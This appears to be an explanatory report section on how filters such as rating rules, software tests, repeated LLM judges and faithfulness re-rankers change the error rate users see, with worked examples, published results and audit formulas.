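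A note can also wrongly call a post misleading. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, looked at posts that X users had asked Grok, X's AI assistant, to verify in January and February 2026. Of the posts that Grok judged accurate, nearly 90% had no note at all, and fewer than 2% displayed a note calling them misleading. Across the whole sample, 3.3% of posts displayed a note. Raters' choices only partly explain why so few posts judged accurate displayed a note, because people had seldom written one.

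Grok's verdicts are an imperfect standard. Another AI system, Perplexity, agreed with about four in five of them, and a literally true post may still deserve a note because it leaves out something important. The filter is also limited, because X never displays notes that defend a post as accurate, however highly people rate them.

### Publishing notes by precedent

In November 2026, Laprevotte proposed publishing a note once its ratings are at least as good as those of notes X has already shown. The proposal addresses the shortage of ratings. Of the undecided notes that met all the other conditions Laprevotte checked, about a third had ratings good enough to pass, but too few of them.

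The rule describes each note by eight numbers, four for each political side. These are the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of ratings, and the number of ratings from people far from the political centre. Support and opposition measure how far each rating is above or below what that rater usually gives. X would publish a note if it met four conditions:

- It is at least as strong on all eight numbers as each of five notes that X has already shown.
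- No note that raters rejected is at least as strong as it on all eight.
- Its total support reaches a minimum.
- It would still pass after one more strongly negative rating from either side.

Laprevotte replayed the rule on 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. It published 75.4% of the notes that X had shown, a median of 0.9 hours earlier than X did, and 35,945 notes that X had not shown. To judge these added notes, Laprevotte used ratings from people to whom X had shown notes at random, who are less likely to have strong feelings about the post. Counting only ratings of "helpful" or "not helpful", 85.8% of the ratings for the added notes were "helpful", compared with 86.5% for notes that only X had published and 90.8% for all of X's published notes.

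Again, these ratings do not measure accuracy. The rule does not take a note's content into account, so if people have approved notes that misdescribe their sources, new notes with the same fault can pass because of those precedents. If X used the rule alongside its present system, it would publish 39.2% more notes. Even at the same error rate, readers would see 39.2% more wrong notes and 39.2% more right ones.

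The rule would also make it easier for accounts working together to get a chosen note published. In Laprevotte's simulations, five established accounts could get 17.7% of their target notes published, up from 4.0% under X's main scoring model. But a single account trying to block a note would succeed only 5.6% of the time, down from 24.4%.

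## Filters built to catch errors: software tests and faithfulness checks

Some filters check for errors directly, unlike ratings, clicks and persuasion scores, which all reward something other than correctness. A software test runs a program and compares its output with the right answer, and a faithfulness checker compares a summary with its source. These filters usually lower the error rate users see, but some errors still get through.

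### Regenerating a program until it passes

A coding system can write programs and test each one until one passes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) explains why this method can't reach arbitrarily high accuracy, however much computing time it has. Each program is a new draw from the same model, so the first to pass is a random draw from all the programs that would pass. If 10% of the passing programs for a task are wrong, the program the system returns has a 10% chance of being wrong, however many tries it took. More tries only raise the chance that the system finds a program that passes.

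The error rate therefore cannot fall below the limit from the first worked example. A proof checker avoids this limit because it accepts only valid proofs. Ordinary tests try only a few inputs, so they can miss errors on the rest.

Stroebl and colleagues measured the floor on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks in which each task has a limited number of tests. They used these tests as the filter, then ran the passing programs through much larger test sets. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. A model's program found them but also cut off the decimals, returning 2 for 2.5. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

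In their figures for Llama 3.1 8B, the model's attempts were right 87% of the time on the easy 58% of HumanEval tasks and 13% of the time on the rest. The tests passed every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

On an easy task, 87% of attempts are right and pass. The other 13% are wrong, but 25% of those also pass (3.25% of all attempts), so 3.6% of passing programs are wrong. On a hard task, 13% of attempts are right and pass and 21.75% are wrong and pass, so 62.6% of passing programs are wrong. Retrying changes neither rate, but it shifts the mix of passing programs toward hard tasks, because most programs that pass on the first attempt are for easy tasks and most that pass later are for hard ones.

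| Tries allowed | Tasks with a right program | Tasks with a wrong program | Tasks with none | Share of returned programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% | 21.0% |
| 5 | 69.8% | 25.3% | 5.0% | 26.6% |
| 10 | 71.4% | 28.0% | 0.6% | 28.2% |
| No limit | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0% | 28.4% |

Without tests, 44.1% of programs would be wrong, so the filter helps no matter how many tries the system makes. But the error rate among returned programs rises with every extra try. A program that passes only after an earlier one failed is wrong 52.5% of the time, so the number of failed attempts is a useful warning sign.

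The best number of tries depends on how much worse a wrong program is than no program. After the first few tries in this example, every three extra right programs come with five more wrong ones. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, two tries are best. If it does twice as much harm, one is best. If it does more than about five times as much harm, the operator would do better not to use the model at all.

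Stroebl and colleagues found much the same when they replayed the models' actual attempts. When a wrong program counted four times as much as a right one, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models tested. When wrong programs did little harm, the best number varied more among the models. For the Code Llama models, the error rate rose slowly with more tries, and the best number was much higher.

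Weaker models also had higher floors, and some could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries. Those models are now mainly of historical interest. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, more than a tenth of the passing programs were wrong. The argument applies to any model whose wrong programs sometimes pass the tests.

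### Better tests and combined checkers

Later work has lowered the floor by improving the tests. A single test often catches few wrong programs. In *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025), one randomly chosen test let through about 80% of the wrong programs that a 3-billion-parameter model wrote for programming-contest problems, and 86% of those from a smaller model. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) started with much better tests and added generated ones for a sample of 300 problems, which cut the average share of wrong programs that passed every test from 8.27% to 2.11%. On a task where 90% of attempts are wrong and every correct program passes, that would lower the floor from 42.7% to 16.0%.

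Adding a test can't let more wrong programs through, but it can reject correct ones, as happened on 134 of the 257 problems that received new tests. If the new tests rejected a fifth of the correct programs in the same example, the floor would be 19.2%. A new test can raise the floor if it rejects a larger share of the correct programs than of the wrong ones.

Rejecting a correct program usually does less harm than accepting a wrong one, since the system can try again. It also seems to be common. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports an audit of one test suite that found 28 defects, of which 24 caused the suite to reject correct work and two caused it to accept incorrect work.

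Tests written by a language model may themselves be wrong. *CVeDRL* (2026) gives a simple model of this. Suppose a generated test is valid with probability p, and a valid test exposes the fault in a wrong program with probability r. A right program passes if the test is valid. A wrong program fails only if the test is valid and exposes the fault. Passing then makes a program likelier to be right only if

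p > 1 / (1 + r).

If valid tests expose half of all faults, choosing a program that passes a test lowers the error rate only when p, the share of tests that are valid, is above two-thirds. At p = 0.6, a test passes 60% of correct programs and 70% of wrong ones, so choosing a program that passes raises the error rate.

In the model, an invalid test passes every wrong program. That is too pessimistic if the mistakes in the test and the program are unrelated, but realistic if both share a misunderstanding. *Verification Trap* (2026) studies shared misunderstandings by putting false premises into programming requests. If a request wrongly says that a list is always sorted, an AI model may write tests that use only sorted lists, and a program that fails on unsorted ones will pass. The paper also has an AI model write tests from a version of the request without the false premise, and uses them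 as a warning signal. An operator will rarely have such a version, because someone would first have to notice that the premise is false.

Another approach is to combine different checkers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) combines many weak ones and notes that high false-positive rates can limit even the combination. When there are many candidates, a checker can reject some right answers and still be useful, as long as the answers it accepts are reliable.

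The benefit of adding a second checker depends on whether the two checkers miss different errors. Suppose half of all answers are wrong, and each checker passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. With one checker, 17.4% of the accepted answers are wrong. Requiring both to accept lowers this to 4.2% if their mistakes are unrelated. If they always accept the same answers, it stays at 17.4%.

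### Asking the same judge many times

Running the same checker repeatedly is easier than finding a second one, but it adds much less. According to *FUSE* (2026), averaging a checker's repeated verdicts makes it consistent but doesn't change its average accuracy on right and wrong answers. This is the paper's explanation for an earlier finding that five verdicts from a strong checker typically work no better than one.

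Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026) are far more optimistic in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They consider tasks with a fixed input and one right answer, such as finding the seventh word of a sentence. A model answers many times, and a judge accepts or rejects each answer. The judge then evaluates the accepted answers repeatedly, and a majority vote decides among them. They prove that the probability of selecting a wrong answer falls exponentially with the number of votes if the judge is better than chance and its verdicts are independent.

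In one test, the model was right 33% of the time, and the judge accepted 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones. After one verdict, 40.4% of the accepted answers are wrong. If an answer must also win a majority of 17 more verdicts, that share falls to 0.8%, according to the formula.

The measured rates matched the formula, but the judge was a simulation that flipped correct verdicts at random, so its errors were independent by design. The experiment supports treating the model's answers as independent draws, but it provides no evidence that a real judge's errors are independent.

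Suppose instead that the judge accepts the same fifth of wrong answers every time, and accepts each of the others 6.25% of the time. It still accepts 25% of wrong answers overall, so the error rate after one verdict is still 40.4%. But 17 more verdicts lower the rate only to 35.4%, because the answers it always accepts pass every vote.

Voting can even do harm. Iyengar proves that, with many candidates, voting does harm when it multiplies the acceptance rate of wrong answers by more than that of right ones. For example, if the judge accepts a wrong answer 60% of the time and a right answer 40% of the time, a majority vote over many judgments will almost always accept the wrong answer and reject the right one.

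### Re-ranking summaries by faithfulness

A filter for summaries has to compare the text with the source, because a summary can't be run like a program. In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) tried this with entailment models, which estimate whether one sentence follows from another. They gave each summary sentence its highest entailment score against any sentence in the article, then picked the summary with the highest average score.

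Re-ranking raised the share of incorrect top summaries from 26% to 29% on 100 news articles. It replaced an incorrect summary with a correct one 11 times and did the reverse 14 times, a difference that could easily be chance. The baseline was the summary the system already ranked first, not a random candidate.

In an earlier sample of 107 articles, each article had both correct and incorrect summaries among its five candidates. A random candidate was wrong 50.7% of the time, the system's first choice 42.1%, and the same entailment model's choice 39.3%. The later result therefore shows that re-ranking failed to improve on the system's own ranking, but it does not show that re-ranking raised the error rate above that of a random candidate. BERT, a stronger model, lowered the rate to 28.0% on the earlier sample, but Falke and colleagues did not have it ready for the final test.

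One example helps explain the failures. An article said that a house built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser had opened for inspection a day after his death. A generated summary said that the house was built for inspection a day after his death. All five entailment models gave this at least a 96% chance of following from the article, probably because the summary reused so many of the article's words.

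Later filters targeted particular kinds of error. In *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Zhao, Cohen and Webber (2020) ranked summaries by whether the article supported their dates, amounts and other quantities. In a preliminary test, people preferred the re-ranked summaries. Zhao, Cohen and Webber also point out that a summary can avoid invented details by using only general phrases. A faithfulness filter may therefore favour vague summaries.

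A narrow filter can also replace one kind of error with another. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*, made new versions of a summary by swapping its names and numbers for others from the article, then had a trained model pick the best version. This changed 13.3% of summaries. In a sample of the changed ones, the faithful share rose from 23.8% to 59.5%. Errors that brought in information from outside the article fell from 71.7% to 9.2%, but errors that misused information from the article rose from 1.7% to 29.1%. For example, one summary said that the former German chancellor Helmut Kohl had died at 87, which was true but not in the article, and the new version changed his age to 39.

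### When one metric does the choosing

In *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) show how easily a filter can overfit to the metric it selects by. They generated ten candidate summaries for each article in XSum, a collection of BBC news stories, and used an automatic faithfulness metric to pick one. Such metrics include FactCC, which classifies summaries as consistent with the source or not; DAE, which looks for unsupported relations between words; and QuestEval, which answers the same questions from the summary and from the source and compares the answers.

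| Metric that chose the summary | FactCC score (higher is better) | DAE error rate (lower is better) | QuestEval score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (system's first choice) | 23.0 | 63.5 | 37.1 |
| FactCC | 41.9 | 63.5 | 37.0 |
| DAE | 23.3 | 50.8 | 37.3 |
| QuestEval | 23.1 | 60.4 | 41.2 |
| Weighted combination | 40.1 | 51.5 | 40.1 |

Choosing outputs by their FactCC score nearly doubled that score but left the other two metrics unchanged. An operator who measured success with FactCC alone would report a large improvement that did not appear in the other metrics.

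The combination, with weights fitted to human judgments, improved all three scores, but this isn't independent evidence because it contains all three metrics. Human raters found no factual errors in 43.5% of the original summaries and 49.5% of the re-ranked ones. With 200 summaries of each kind, that gain could be due to chance, although the share with major errors also fell, from 44.5% to 36.5%. On a second collection, CNN/DailyMail, 98.0% of the original summaries had no errors, so there was little room for improvement.

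A filter can improve faithfulness without targeting it. Ravaut, Joty and Chen (2022), in *SummaReranker*, trained a model to pick the candidate summaries that best matched human-written ones. Three people compared its picks with the summaries chosen without re-ranking, 50 from each of three collections. On average, they judged the re-ranked summary more faithful more often than the original.

*Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (Ri, Deas and McKeown, 2025) used newer models on the harder task of summarizing one political side's view of a topic from several articles. Llama-3.1-8B wrote nine summaries, and another language model scored them for faithfulness and coverage of the main points. Human annotators judged that the articles supported 64.2% of the points in unselected summaries and 67.3% in selected ones.

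Most of this gain came from including more supported points, which rose from 1.34 to 1.54 per summary. The error rate per point fell, but readers saw almost as many unsupported points as before (0.74 per summary, down from 0.77). Training the model to prefer its own higher-scoring summaries did more, raising the supported share to 72.4% and lowering unsupported points to 0.62 per summary.

Ri and colleagues also tested the scoring methods on summaries with known errors. A language model's faithfulness scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the correct scores across all summaries, but picked the better of two summaries of the same article only 54% of the time. AlignScore, a model built to check factual consistency, had a lower correlation of 0.65 but picked the better summary 77% of the time. As with the general-purpose judges, a method's correlation across all outputs was a poor guide to how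 well it chose among outputs for the same input.

### Three ways to combine appeal and faithfulness

Most operators want outputs that are both appealing and faithful. They can add each candidate's appeal and faithfulness scores, check every candidate for faithfulness and rank those that pass by appeal, or rank all candidates by appeal and check only the top one.

A weighted sum is convenient because it combines the scores into a single number for choosing an output. Wan and colleagues used one to stop their system from copying too much of the article, weighting faithfulness at 75% and original wording at 25%. The summaries became more original but slightly less faithful. This trade-off is riskier when the other score measures appeal.

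In the first worked example, the system writes five candidate summaries. Of all candidates, 10% are wrong, and 20% of right summaries and 50% of wrong ones are striking. This section adds a check that passes 95% of right summaries, 10% of plain wrong ones and 30% of striking wrong ones. The check might miss striking errors more often because an invented motive, for instance, is harder to check than a wrong date.

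Suppose a weighted sum gives a summary 3 points for being striking and 2 for passing the check. A striking summary that fails then scores 3, and a plain one that passes scores 2. If none of the striking summaries in a pool pass, the system shows a striking one that failed. This happens in 8.7% of requests, but about 80% of the summaries shown in those cases are wrong. These wrong summaries, all of which the check had flagged, account for more than half of the errors users see.

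| Method, with five candidates | Shown error rate | Requests with nothing to show |
|---|---|---|
| Random candidate, no check | 10.0% | 0% |
| Rank by appeal, no check | 17.6% | 0% |
| Weighted sum | 12.3% | 0% |
| Rank by appeal, check only the winner | 5.9% | 16.8% |
| Check all, then rank by appeal | 5.4% | Almost 0% |
| Check all, then pick at random | 2.3% | Almost 0% |

Giving 2 points for being striking and 3 for passing would fix this example, because no failed summary could then beat one that passed. With scores on a fine scale, however, a summary with a poor faithfulness score can still win by being much more striking than the others, unless summaries must meet a minimum faithfulness score.

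Ranking summaries by appeal raises the error rate users see, even when a check has filtered the summaries first. Of the summaries that pass the check, 2.3% are wrong, but ranking them by appeal raises the error rate users see to 5.4%. Three-quarters of the wrong summaries that pass are striking, compared with a fifth of the right ones, so the ranking favours the errors the check missed. With a very large pool, the rate rises to 8.1%.

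Checking only the winner takes one check instead of five, but leaves some requests without a summary. Writing five new candidates whenever the winner fails would give those requests a summary, but the error rate would stay at 5.9%, for the same reason that retries don't make a passing program more reliable. The system can instead check candidates in ranked order until one passes, as a publisher can with headlines. It then shows the same summary as it would after checking all five, and usually needs only one or two checks. It should not replace a failed winner with an unchecked candidate.

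### Auditing what users see

An audit of the shown error rate has to sample outputs that users saw, because a sample from the full pool of outputs would miss the effect of selection. The best source is usually a log of what the system displayed. If some outputs reach many more people than others, sampling from the log in proportion to views estimates the error rate readers encounter.

The audit also needs a checker that the filter did not use. In the last example, every summary shown has already passed the check, so running it again would find no errors, although 5.4% of the summaries are wrong. Stroebl and colleagues note that they would have missed the gaps they found if they had used the original tests as both filter and benchmark. Ri and colleagues kept the model that scored candidates separate from the automatic evaluators. Two models can still miss the same errors, so people should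 compare at least part of the sample with the sources.

Suppose an audit checks 400 shown outputs from different requests and finds that 18% are wrong. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.18 × 0.82 / 400) = 0.038,

or about 4 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 14% and 22%. To see what selection did, the auditor also has to check random candidates from the same pools, without knowing which ones the system showed. If 10% of 400 random candidates are wrong, the difference is 8 points with a margin of roughly 5, so selection has very probably raised the error rate. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% would take about 3,800 outputs of each kind.

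These margins cover only luck in sampling, not mistakes by the checker. If the checker catches a share c of wrong outputs and wrongly flags a share a of right ones, then

true error rate = (measured rate − a) / (c − a).

If a checker catches 90% of wrong outputs, flags 8% of right ones, and flags 18% of all outputs, the true error rate is 12.2%. An auditor can estimate the catch rate c and the false-alarm rate a by having people recheck both flagged and unflagged outputs. The rechecked outputs should be ones that users saw, because errors that got past one filter may be harder to spot than typical errors in the pool.
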